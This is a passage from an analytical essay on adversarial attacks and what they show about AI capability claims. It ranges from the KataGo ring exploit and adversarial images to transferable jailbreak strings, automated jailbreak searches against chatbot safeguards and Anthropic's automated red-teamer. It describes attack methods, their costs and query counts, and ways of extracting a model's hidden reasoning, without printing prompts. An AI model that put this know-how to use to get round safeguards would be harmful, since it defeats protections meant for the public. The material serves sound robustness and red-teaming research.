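Earlier studies disagree about how similarly people and classifiers respond to adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could reliably predict which label a machine would give to an adversarial image. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. But predicting a machine's mistake is different from making it, so the experiments with upside-down controls are better evidence of human weakness.

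A closer parallel to the Go attack is an adversary that responds to a person's choices one at a time. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built such adversaries using neural networks that model how people choose, and tested them on three tasks: choosing between options for rewards, holding back a response, and making decisions that involve another player. In all three, the adversary steered people towards the behaviour it was trained to produce. For the first task, the researchers changed the software to fetch the rewards from a server before every choice, so that the adversary could respond to what each person had done so far.

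So automated adversaries can exploit people too. But someone who keeps choosing the option that has paid best may be behaving sensibly, even if an adversary arranged the payments. That is a much milder failure than repeatedly losing at a game in which one is an expert.

### One planted article

The largest gap between people and machines comes from a study of web search. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, generated four imaginary worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and wrote 587 questions that a model could answer only by searching. In the attacked version, they put one false article, detailed and plausible, with invented studies and figures, at the top of the first page of search results. Several other articles gave the right answer, and there was no limit on how many the model could read.

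GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, answered 65.1 percent of the questions correctly without the false article and 18.2 percent with it. It did little extra checking when the article was present, averaging 6.61 searches and page views per question, compared with 6.45 without it. People using the same search tool scored 98 percent without the article and 93 percent with it.

Shah and Ozgur present the human result only as a check that the questions were answerable. The human sample was small, at 50 questions from one of the four worlds, but chance alone could hardly explain a gap between 93 and 18 percent. More seriously, each person answered the same question both with and without the false article. Shah and Ozgur varied the order and put other questions in between, but someone who had already found the right answer may have remembered it. They also told people that the world was invented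 and that some articles might be false. They warned the models about unreliable sources too, but didn't tell them that the world was invented.

The study is fair in a way the image experiments are not, because people and models faced the same kind of false article and nobody tuned it to either through repeated attempts. That also means the study can't show how people would do against an adversary that had practised on them.

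### People cannot be copied, frozen or reset

The adversary that beat KataGo trained against a series of fixed KataGo versions, learning to beat each one. The researchers could run many copies of KataGo at once, start a new game whenever they liked, and look up how KataGo would probably reply in any position. KataGo kept no memory of earlier games, whereas a professional who had lost two large rings of stones would start to watch for them. No professional would agree to play all the games that the training required.

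Researchers who attack people therefore practise on a substitute, such as ten image classifiers or a model of human choice, and hope that the attack carries over. When it works only slightly, people may be more robust than machines, or they may be just as vulnerable to attacks that can't be found with a substitute. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities in discussing why their attacks mostly failed on people with unlimited time. Ford and colleagues' result about noise gives some support to the second, since it should apply to any classifier that makes occasional errors, human or machine. If it does apply to people, there may be faint changes to a picture of a cat that would make you see a dog, and nobody has a way to find them.

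Nobody has subjected a person to the search that KataGo faced, so the claim that people are generally better than machines at withstanding optimised attacks is untested. This does much less to excuse KataGo's failure, because amateurs can avoid the ring without special training, and we can establish that without running the same search on a copy of a human brain.

Attackers outside the laboratory have much the same advantage, because developers release many identical copies of a system, and an attacker can practise on one and use the result on another. Tseng and colleagues suggest reducing that advantage by letting a program keep learning while adversaries train against it. Like a person, the program might then avoid losing to the same attack twice.

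## Whether a failure transfers, and what that says about its cause

A failure counts against a capability claim only if it comes from the system and not from a flaw in the test. This third premise is often hard to check, because the same wrong answer can have different causes. Researchers can learn something about the cause by repeating the attack on another system, on a reworded input, or on a later version of the same system.

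### Three possible causes

A system may fail a test item because it lacks a skill that the task requires. It may instead fail because of a quirk, an accident of one network's training that probably wouldn't recur if the same training were run again. Or the item itself may be faulty, as when the answer key is wrong or an altered picture no longer matches its label.

| Cause | Other systems | Reworded or altered inputs | Retrained versions |
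|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Fail too, if their training was similar | Still cause failures, as long as they require the skill | Keep failing until training teaches the skill |
| Quirk of one network | Mostly succeed | Often remove the failure | Often lose this failure and may gain others |
| Faulty test input | "Fail" too, as do careful people | Remove the failure once someone corrects the fault | Keep "failing", however good they become |

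We would expect a failure to transfer to other systems whether it came from a missing skill or a faulty input. If a teacher's answer key contains a mistake, the best pupils will all be marked wrong on that question, but this doesn't show that they share a gap in their knowledge. So a failure that transfers is evidence of a missing skill only once someone has checked the input, ideally by seeing whether careful people get it right.

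When a failure transfers between two systems, it is better evidence that they lack a skill if the systems are unrelated. Two networks can share a quirk because one was trained on the other's outputs or because both started from the same weights.

### Thirteen wins against other Go programs

Wang and colleagues took the adversary that beats KataGo by capturing rings of stones and ran it, with no further training, against two other strong programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). Both programs ran at settings that win most games against KataGo at 128 visits, which should make them stronger than any human. The adversary's search still modeled its opponents as KataGo, so it kept mispredicting their moves.

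These win rates are much lower than the 97.3 percent against KataGo, and one reader of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* commented that they looked like evidence of a quirk. The reader withdrew the point after a member of Wang's team explained why even 3.5 percent demonstrates a flaw.

The explanation uses Elo ratings. A player rated d points below an opponent should win a fraction

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

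of their games. For a win rate of 3.5 percent, d is 400 × log₁₀(0.965/0.035), or about 576 points. The world's top player had a rating of 3,828 at the time, so a person who beat that player in 3.5 percent of games would have a rating of about 3,250 and a place in the world's top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than the top player, so the same result against it should imply an even higher rating. Yet the adversary loses to the team member who made the argument, a self-described weak amateur. General skill at Go can't explain its wins.

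With only five wins, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 percent. But even 1 percent would imply a rating of about 3,030, far too high for a player with a beginner's rank. The games themselves are stronger evidence, because the adversary won them by capturing rings, as it does against KataGo. Kellin Pelrine also used the method to beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and others have used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

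The low win rates mostly reflect how closely the adversary had adapted to KataGo. For example, the transformer program built by Tseng and colleagues, playing at 512 visits, lost only 2.5 percent of its games against the original adversary. After the adversary trained against it, the program lost most of its games, even with far more search.

The passing exploit shows that an attack can fail to transfer even to a system with the same weakness. As the passing adversary trained against KataGo's strongest network, its win rate against a much earlier version fell to about 22 percent. Yet the earlier version was extremely prone to passing too soon. When it played without search, it lost every game to a simple program that placed stones at random and passed whenever that would win. With the patch against early passing, it stopped losing to that program. The adversary had become too specialised to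 exploit the earlier version's weakness reliably.

A tester who wants to know whether two systems share a weakness should adapt the attack to the new system before concluding anything from the attack's failure.

### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu, KataGo's developer, has proposed an explanation for why so many programs misjudge rings. In a convolutional network, each layer lets a point on the board receive information only from the points next to it. To count a long chain's liberties, the network has to pass partial counts along the chain, one step per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

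Suppose a chain has four sections with 1, 2, 0 and 1 liberties. The first section passes on a count of 1, the second raises it to 3, the third leaves it at 3, and the fourth raises it to 4, which is correct. If the fourth section also connects to the first, the chain forms a ring. The count of 4 then returns to the first section, which adds its liberty again, and after a second lap the total is 8. A network that counted this way would rate the ring as much safer than it is and so would not defend it.

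To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already included, which takes more of its capacity and is harder to learn. Wu thinks large vulnerable rings are too rare for training to push the network much toward replacing the simpler method. One appears in a professional game every few years and usually makes the Go news.

Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions. He takes a position that KataGo misjudges and breaks the ring, while keeping the inner group surrounded and preserving the other features that matter to the fight. Across many positions, the misjudgement goes away, whether most of the ring's liberties are inside or outside. The LessWrong post expresses doubt that rings fully explain the failure, since KataGo solves simpler problems involving interior liberties. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo handles those problems well when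 there is no large ring and fails when there is one.

In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, Wu, who posts there as "lightvector", recalls also trying Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably MiniGo when the ring weakness first came to light in about 2020 or 2021. They all made the same misjudgement. He therefore already knew that KataGo misjudged rings when Wang and colleagues built their adversary. The adversary added a way to create such a ring from an empty board and win with it.

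RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know that a network has a concept of living and dead groups, let alone a mistaken one. Wu answered, "Definitely it's not proven!" But he pointed out that KataGo predicts who will end up owning each point on the board, so one can change a single connection and watch the predictions change. Years earlier, he had also trained shallower networks and seen information about a group's safety fade partway along a long chain, as the telephone comparison would suggest.

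Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in two positions that differed by one stone, which completed the ring in only one of them. The activity was fairly similar through layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few channels at layer 26. The same channels stood out when they compared the original network with a later one that had trained on ring positions. This suggests where the network treats rings differently, but not that it counts liberties in the way Wu describes. Wu's confidence of above 70 percent applied to the general idea that convolution and a shortage of examples cause the failure, not to every detail.

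### Convolution, self-play or too few rings

In a transformer, any point can use information from any other point within a single layer, so the information doesn't have to pass from neighbour to neighbour. If convolution were the whole problem, a transformer should handle rings well. Before anyone had tried it, Wu said he had "no idea" what would happen.

Tseng and colleagues' transformer program lost to the ring attack and misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board, where the rings are fairly small. They concluded that convolution does not cause the vulnerability, though they left open that a much deeper transformer might avoid it. The result shows only that a network can have the weakness without convolution. KataGo's network may still miscount liberties for the reason Wu gives, while the transformer makes a similar mistake for a different reason.

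Tseng and colleagues instead suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself, with the same tendencies, may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes.

An experiment by Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, makes that suspicion less convincing. (This Wu is not KataGo's developer.) The researchers trained two small networks for the full-size board on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. One used only convolutional layers, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Each network played 720 games against the ring adversary, starting from 24 positions that already had a ring on the board. The convolutional network lost 70 percent of its games, and the mixed network lost 24 percent.

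A small network's predictions suggest a more specific problem than general weakness, though weakness alone could make it lose from such positions. Ju and colleagues had both networks predict who would own the stones in the ring, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and measured the average squared error. Always predicting 0 would score 1. The convolutional network scored 2.58, so it was often confident and wrong. The mixed network scored 1.07, which is much better but still no better than always predicting 0.

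So neither convolution nor self-play is necessary for a network to misjudge rings. Neither experiment removed both, since the transformer program learned by self-play and both of Ju's networks contained convolutional layers. But both experiments used training games in which rings are rare, as they are in human games and self-play alike. The part of Wu's explanation about scarce examples has therefore held up better than the part about convolution.

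KataGo itself now has transformer networks. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the online Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The improvement may well extend to fights over rings, but the earlier transformer program is a good reason to test that with a new adversary.

Whatever its exact cause, the ring failure is consistent with a missing skill. It appears in programs from several developers, persists when the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it change, and returns in retrained versions of KataGo once an adversary has had time to adapt. The input isn't faulty either, since the positions are legal and amateurs know what to do in them.

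### Wrong labels that taught networks the right answers

Attacks on image classifiers also transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that many of their altered pictures also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on different pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offered an influential explanation.

They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, and a network trained on it in the usual way. They altered each training picture slightly so that the network assigned it to a different category, then relabelled it with that category. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

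When the wrong labels were random, the new network classified 63.3 percent of the normal pictures correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and about 95 percent for ordinary training. In a harder version, every category had one fixed wrong label. The network still classified 43.7 percent of the normal pictures correctly, whereas one that had learned from the visible contents of the training pictures would have learned the wrong label for each category and misclassified nearly every normal picture.

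The new network can only have learned this from the faint alterations. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that ordinary pictures contain patterns that help predict the category but are too subtle for people to notice. Networks use these patterns, and an attacker can alter them without changing what a person sees. This would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar pictures will tend to pick up the same patterns. Consistent with this, the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also the most vulnerable to attacks transferred from another network.

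On this account, it is hard to say whether the failure is the network's own. The network has learned something true about the pictures, but the pattern it relies on isn't what people mean by "cat". The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, suggests that some of these patterns may be artefacts, which arise from the interaction between real data and the way a network processes it. He compares them to lens flare in a photograph. A viewer could mistake the flare for an object in the scene, but one who understands lenses can use it to tell where the sun was. Buckner thinks we would lose something valuable by discarding such patterns, but that it would be dangerous to rely on them without understanding them.

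Later work narrowed the claim made by Ilyas and colleagues. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran built altered pictures that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. New networks trained on those pictures learned nothing useful about normal pictures. Image attacks can therefore exploit either patterns that many networks share or a quirk of one network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that the shared patterns were of little use to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. They describe the patterns as shortcuts specific to one way of training.

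That makes image attacks look more like the ring failure than they did in 2019. In both cases, transfer shows that similar training leads different networks to the same shortcut, but not that the shortcut reflects anything a person would need to know about cats or Go.

### Attacked pictures that people also misread

Some of the failures researchers count in these tests are faults in the test. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to resist attacks on CIFAR-10. Their best classifier labelled about 74 percent of pictures correctly under a standard set of attacks, a record at the time. They projected that with larger networks and more data, accuracy would level off at around 90 percent.

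To find out why, they showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best classifier. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90 percent, because some alterations had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fit. On that estimate, about 10 of the classifier's 26 percentage points of error came from pictures that people also get "wrong". The human test was small, so the share is uncertain, but the classifier's answers for those pictures may have been more accurate than the original labels.

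Pictures altered so much that people would label them differently should transfer extremely well, because any classifier that sees as people do will also give the new label. Anyone who takes transfer as proof of a shared weakness would therefore count the least valid items in the test as the strongest evidence. The problem grows as systems improve. A few bad labels hardly matter when a classifier fails on most attacked pictures, but they can account for most of the errors of a nearly perfect classifier.

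### Cats, savings and a hint of 175

Reasoning models write so much before answering that attacking them directly is slow and expensive. Rajeev and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for distracting sentences that caused failures on DeepSeek V3, then tried them on DeepSeek R1. About 20 percent of the failures appeared to transfer, but only about half of those, or roughly 55 problems, were genuine.

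Even those failures may not all come from the added text. A model that fails at random on 2 percent of attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once in the search's 20 attempts. A search can therefore collect chance errors along with real weaknesses. It makes sense to separate the two by running each altered problem several more times on the original model before trying it on any other.

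The three all-purpose sentences are a better test of transfer, because the researchers chose them in advance and added them to every problem. One was a claim that cats sleep for most of their lives, another was advice to save at least 20 percent of one's earnings, and the third was a question about whether the answer might be around 175. But R1's 4.5 percent error rate counts a problem as failed if R1 got it wrong with any of the three, so a fair baseline also needs three tries at each unaltered problem. At R1's original error rate of 1.5 percent, three independent tries would produce at least one error 4.4 percent of the time.

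The sentences also test different things. The remark about cats has nothing to do with any of the problems, so a model that changes its answer because of it has failed to ignore irrelevant text. The advice about savings can change what a problem about money means, as it did with Kim's store. The question about 175 is a misleading hint, and people also tend to shift their answers towards a number someone has just suggested. Only the failures caused by the remark about cats are clear evidence of a missing skill, and pooling the results hides how many of those there were.

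DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, so the two may share quirks as well as gaps in their skills. Rajeev and colleagues also saw the effect in a version of Alibaba's Qwen model, but DeepSeek had trained that version on R1's answers. Transfer to a model developed without DeepSeek's models or their outputs would be much stronger evidence about reasoning models in general.

### Triggers that work on one model and many requests

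Other attacks on language models add text that no person would write. A program uses the model's gradient to adjust a string of word fragments until adding the string to a forbidden request gets the model to comply. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, optimised such strings on small open models and found that they also worked on several commercial ones. They worked much better on OpenAI's GPT models than on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers suggested that this was because one of their small models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. If that is right, much of the transfer came from the similarity between Vicuna and the GPT models.

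Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the idea more broadly in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They tried strings of this kind on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. A model's vulnerability depended heavily on how its developer had trained it to refuse harmful requests. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to attack, even with strings optimised directly on them. Models trained only to imitate examples of good answers were easy to attack, although they looked safe in ordinary tests.

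On those weaker models, most of the strings also worked for kinds of harmful request that the search had never used. So a string can fail on other models and still work for many kinds of harmful request on the model it came from. Poor transfer between models suggests that the exact string exploits a quirk of one model, but a string that works across requests shows that the model's refusals have a general weakness. Testers who report that an attack "did not transfer" should say whether they tried it on other models or on other requests.

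Models have changed a lot since 2024, and nonsense strings are no longer the main concern. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes the vulnerability of recent Claude models as "contextual, not lexical", meaning that it depends more on the situation an attacker describes than on particular words. About 50,000 attempts to disguise harmful requests with ready-made text transformations succeeded at most 0.2 percent of the time, while attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded far more often.

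The study also compared attack success rates across successive releases, which is relevant to the prediction about retrained versions. The overall rate fell from 5.76 percent on Opus 4.8 to 2.72 percent on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19 percent on Fable 5.1. The rise was largest for single-message persuasion, which worked 0.42 percent of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63 percent on Fable 5.1.

Part of the increase came from Fable 5.1 answering more prompts, 76.4 percent of a matched adversarial set compared with 56.1 percent for Fable 5. Attacks that search through a branching tree of possible prompts succeeded 5.02 percent of the time on Fable 5 and 8.75 percent on Fable 5.1. Among prompts that each model answered, the rates were closer, at 9.7 and 12.1 percent. Counting only answered prompts did not remove the difference for persuasion, and the study treats that difference as a real loss of robustness.

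Given these figures, a developer can't assume that a new version is as resistant as the old one, even when the version number has barely changed. The attacks adapted to each model, so the figures don't show whether a particular prompt that worked on one release would work on the next.

### Which claims each kind of failure affects

Once people have confirmed that the input is fair, a failure that transfers between unrelated systems counts against claims about the whole class of systems. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the transformer program all failed against the ring attack. Their failures count against the claim that the strongest Go programs had all learned to tell living groups from dead ones, in a way that KataGo's losses alone could not.

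Transfer also affects any plan to have one system check another. Suppose two programs each misjudge one position in a thousand. If their mistakes were independent, both would misjudge the same position one time in a million, but if they misjudge the same positions, the second program adds no protection. A Go player who used Leela Zero to check KataGo's evaluation of a large ring would probably get the same wrong answer from both.

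A failure that doesn't transfer counts fully against claims about the system that failed, though not against claims about other systems. A jailbreak that works on only one model still refutes a claim that the model can't do what the jailbreak made it do, and that model is the one the developer's customers are using.

A quirk usually weakens a claim about competence less than a missing skill does. If a model gets a problem wrong when one strange string is attached but right with a thousand similar strings, it is reasonable to say that it can do the problem, with an odd exception. If a model fails whenever a problem contains an irrelevant fact, the claim needs to be narrower, such as "can solve problems that contain only relevant information".

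Failures specific to one version of a system can still be evidence of a general problem. Wang and colleagues concluded that different versions of KataGo have their own vulnerabilities, because an adversary trained on one version did worse against another, even when the other was the weaker player. If new searches find a different failure in every version, that pattern counts against the training method even if no single failure transfers. The evidence is then how many searches were tried and how many found nothing.

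## Attacker access, cost and realistic threats

A failure can be a system's own and still fall outside what its developer claimed. The second premise of the argument against capability claims is that the claim covers the adversary's input. This is fairly easy to check in Go, because the rules define what an opponent may do. Spam filters and chatbots have no such rules, so people disagree about which attackers a claim about them should cover.

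CSET compares the choice of testers' tools to a bank testing its vault. A bank that fears burglars might give its testers lockpicks and rope. If it fears that a con artist will talk an employee into opening the vault, it would give them personnel files. Testers with the wrong equipment can leave the bank with a false sense of security. If they break in with equipment that no burglar will ever have, it is less obvious what the bank should conclude.

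### Knocking over the stop sign

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue for discounting such break-ins. They ask researchers to specify their threat model, including what the attacker can change. Most work on images had assumed that an attacker could make only changes too small to notice, but Gilmer and colleagues found few real situations that impose this limit. In the popular example of a self-driving car that misreads a subtly altered stop sign, someone who wants to cause a crash could instead cover the sign or knock it over, as the wind sometimes does.

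The usual assumption that changes must be invisible also makes the attacker too weak. A spammer can rewrite an entire message, and someone streaming a pirated football match can crop it, tilt it or change its colours as long as it stays watchable. A filter that resists invisible changes may still fail against these visible ones. How a filter handles invisible changes is therefore poor evidence of whether it stops spammers or pirates.

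In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined real phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector, which judges web pages by their appearance. They found easy tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. They want researchers to count all the resources an attack takes, including human effort, and to remember that a model is usually one part of a larger system.

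This is good evidence of what phishing attackers needed to do in 2022, but it doesn't show what they were capable of. Someone who can get past a detector with a blurred logo has no reason to try anything harder. If the detector's developer fixes that weakness, or more difficult methods become easier or cheaper, attackers may change their methods.

Attackers may also avoid the model's defences altogether, without needing a clever input. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 contractors had access to models with the filters switched off, and that the same setting switched off the logging of suspicious conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors that supplied the contractors.

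Suppose this route cost an attacker $1,000 in time and effort, and an optimised jailbreak that produced the same answers cost $50,000 (both figures are invented). Blocking the jailbreak would do little for public safety until the company had also dealt with the contractors. That is a sound argument about what to fix first, but it doesn't support the claim that the filter stops such requests, because a $50,000 jailbreak refutes that claim as well as a cheap one would.

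### Assuming that the attacker knows the system

Security engineers usually reply that designers are bad at guessing what attackers will know. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should need only its key to stay secret, since the enemy might capture the system and an army can easily change a key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later reduced this to the assumption that the enemy knows the system.

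The rule doesn't fully apply to AI, because a neural network has no short key that a developer can replace after a leak. Everything the network has learned is in its weights, and anyone who steals them has a permanent working copy. A developer that guards its weights well can reasonably object to a test that assumes every attacker has them.

But many developers publish their weights, as KataGo's do. Everyone then has full access, and a claim about the system in public use has to remain true when people use that access. Someone with a published chatbot's weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so its resistance to clever prompts is weak evidence of what a determined user can get from it.

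Security engineers also expect attacks to become cheaper, as the attack on KataGo did within a few years. If an hour on one V100 chip costs a dollar, the 2,223 GPU-days used for the original cyclic adversary cost about $53,000. The later adversary that Tseng and colleagues adapted to a hardened KataGo needed another 293 GPU-days, or about $7,000. Kellin Pelrine needed no computing power to carry out the attack once he had studied the games. A developer's claim that depends on the cost of an attack can therefore stop being true within two years.

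Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports on an August open letter from more than 100 companies. They warned that AI was also making sophisticated attacks on ordinary software cheaper and more accessible, so organisations had only months to prepare.

Giving testers more access than attackers will have also makes up for some of the time testers lack. An attacker can spend months on a released model, but a developer may have only days to test it before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving American and British government testers several versions of the company's models, including some with no protection, and reports that this helped them discover more sophisticated weaknesses.

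Not every claim about an AI system is a worst-case claim. If a developer says only that its filter stops casual misuse, the claim isn't refuted when government specialists with special access break the filter. But the developer can't then use that claim to reassure people about specialists.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that no test of a model alone can establish whether it is safe. Their main example is phishing. A criminal may ask a chatbot for a polite email inviting a customer to look at a web page. The email itself is harmless because the danger is in the linked page, which the chatbot never sees. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse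 have to be outside the model, for instance in software that scans incoming mail.

If they are right, we can't tell which inputs "this model is safe" covers until someone specifies who will use the model, for what, and with what other protection. A jailbreak found by an automated adversary refutes the claim that the model refuses certain requests. But it may add very little danger if the same information is easy to find elsewhere or if other defences stop people from using it. The reverse happened with the contractors' access, where good filters protected nobody because the company had turned them off.

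The argument is most convincing for tasks like writing emails, where good and bad uses look alike. It is weaker when the answer itself is dangerous, as with detailed instructions for making a weapon that few people know how to make. Giving those to a stranger is unsafe in almost any context, and a model with published weights may have no safeguards around it. The argument also has little bearing on claims about skill, because whether KataGo can recognize that a ring of stones is in danger doesn't depend on who is playing against it or why.

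### What each attack required

An attacker may need much less access to use a failure than to find it, as Pelrine's wins over KataGo showed. With a closed model, the attacker must also run the search from accounts that the developer controls. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that automated search could defeat safeguards that had almost always withstood thousands of hours of human testing. The institute's researchers spent months developing the method and worked from accounts that the companies had exempted from banning.

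| What the attacker needs | To find the ring attack on KataGo | To use the ring attack | To repeat the UK institute's search against Anthropic's safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy of the program, but no need to inspect the weights | No | No |
| Queries | Unlimited, on the attacker's own computers | One ordinary game | About 660,000 |
| Accounts | None | At most an ordinary account on a Go server | Accounts that the company will not ban |
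| Expertise | A machine-learning research team | A good amateur who has studied the method | Specialists, for weeks or months |
| Money | About $53,000 at a dollar per GPU-hour | Practically nothing | About $330, not counting staff time |

The search against the chatbot safeguard cost far less in computing than the search against KataGo, but ordinary attackers would struggle to get enough accounts. Suppose that half of the 660,000 queries triggered a warning and that the company closed any account after 100 warnings. The attacker would go through 3,300 accounts, and the company would probably notice the pattern long before that. The attack on KataGo was expensive to find, but anyone with the money and skill could search for it on a downloaded copy for months without the developers knowing.

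For a claim about what KataGo can do against people, though, it doesn't matter how much effort it took to find the attack. Pelrine won ordinary games, so any such claim covers them. The second premise concerns only whether somebody could present the input under the conditions of the claim. The effort needed to discover the input affects how soon anyone is likely to do that.

The safeguard in the table is a harder case. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) described an early version of it as robust to thousands of hours of human red-teaming. Taken literally, that claim is about human testers, so no program can refute it. According to UK AISI, Anthropic also designed the safeguard to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. But the automated search does refute a stronger conclusion that readers might easily have drawn, that the safeguard would be hard for anyone to break.

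### How automation changes the price of skill

Much of the case for discounting elaborate attacks is that the people who can carry them out are expensive, but automated testers are bringing that cost down. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of building an in-house method that could match all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Bug bounties pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic met the goal on October 6 and announced this on October 19. In November it published further results and gave the system's name, Anvil.

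Anvil and the bounty hunters attacked the same filters, which are meant to block help with biological weapons. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) describes 24 comparisons, covering eight challenges for each of three generations of filter. Anvil's best finding was more severe than the best human one in 23 comparisons and equally severe in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties were open for weeks or months.

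The comparisons reuse the same eight challenges, so they provide less evidence than 24 separate tests would. They also depend on how one grades severity, and Anthropic has itself pointed out that the field has no agreed way to do this. Even so, a result this lopsided is hard to attribute to the grading.

In *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) covered a separate test of safeguards that hide a model's private reasoning from users. Anvil got its first substantial leak after 435 requests, and human experts got theirs after about 102,200. The experts needed 235 times as many, but that ratio is based on one success each. If each side had a constant chance of success per request, these results would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 6 to 9,000. Better evidence is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 target tasks by the time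 it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak.

The experts must have used software too, because they averaged about one request a second over the little more than 27 hours they took to reach that first leak. So the contest was between people using scripts and a program that also decided what to try. The worst leaks on each side were about equally severe, so Anvil's advantage was in speed and coverage.

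Most of Anvil's advantage over people seems to have come from carrying out familiar ideas more thoroughly, so a developer would be wrong to dismiss most of its results as exotic. Anthropic sorted samples of the attacks on the biological filters into 54 kinds. People and Anvil had both used 30 of them, only people had used 18, and only Anvil had used 6. Anvil scored better on 21 of the 30 that both had used. Since these were samples, some kinds may have looked exclusive to one side by chance.

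An outsider who wanted to run attacks like Anvil's would need a powerful model that doesn't refuse to attack other models, which for now gives the developer a head start. Anvil runs on Anthropic's own model, Claude, with Claude's safeguards turned off. When Anthropic left them on, they blocked up to 97 percent of the attack sessions, mostly at the first request. Anvil also tended to do better with a stronger model behind it.

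Anthropic's results also help to answer Apruzzese and colleagues' doubt about whether tests like these have anything to do with real attackers. As the company improved the safeguards on hidden reasoning, they became stronger against both Anvil and real users. The number of requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed rose from 2,631 to 9,003 on Opus 5.5, and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1. Over the same period, the success rate of attempts in real traffic fell from 33.8 percent to zero on Fable 5.1, and from 18.6 to 8.1 percent on the older Opus 5. Anthropic made other improvements at the same time, so Anvil can't account for all of that decline.

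Given the figures of 9,003 and 3,764 requests, a developer could also claim that getting the hidden reasoning out takes thousands of requests. This is more useful than claiming that nobody can do it, which Anvil disproved with its first success. The claim about requests is still true after many successes, and the developer can check whether the number is going up or down.

The number of failures also depends on which claim is being tested. Outside experts tried 22 combinations of hacking task and protected model, and reported breaking 11. Anthropic rejected nine of those, leaving two, because a model with weaker protection, or none, had done part of the work. That rule makes sense because the company was measuring whether one model's safeguards held, but a criminal wouldn't care which model did which part. Anyone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument should want to see both numbers.

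### How cryptographers treat the same kind of finding

Cryptographers have never asked whether a person could have found a weakness unaided. Their claims also specify how much computation an attack should take. A good cipher with a 128-bit key is supposed to have no attack much faster than trying all 2^128 keys. If someone finds a method that takes 2^126 steps, cryptographers record it as a flaw because it is four times as fast as trying every key. Nobody's messages are at risk, because a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need nearly three trillion years to finish. Cryptographers see no conflict in saying that the attack slightly weakens the designer's claim but leaves users as safe as before.

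Cryptographers apply the same standard to weaknesses that AI systems find. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had helped researchers find two new attacks. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other worked on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with some of its repeated scrambling steps removed. Neither affected any system in use, but cryptographers study cut-down ciphers to learn how much safety margin the full version has.

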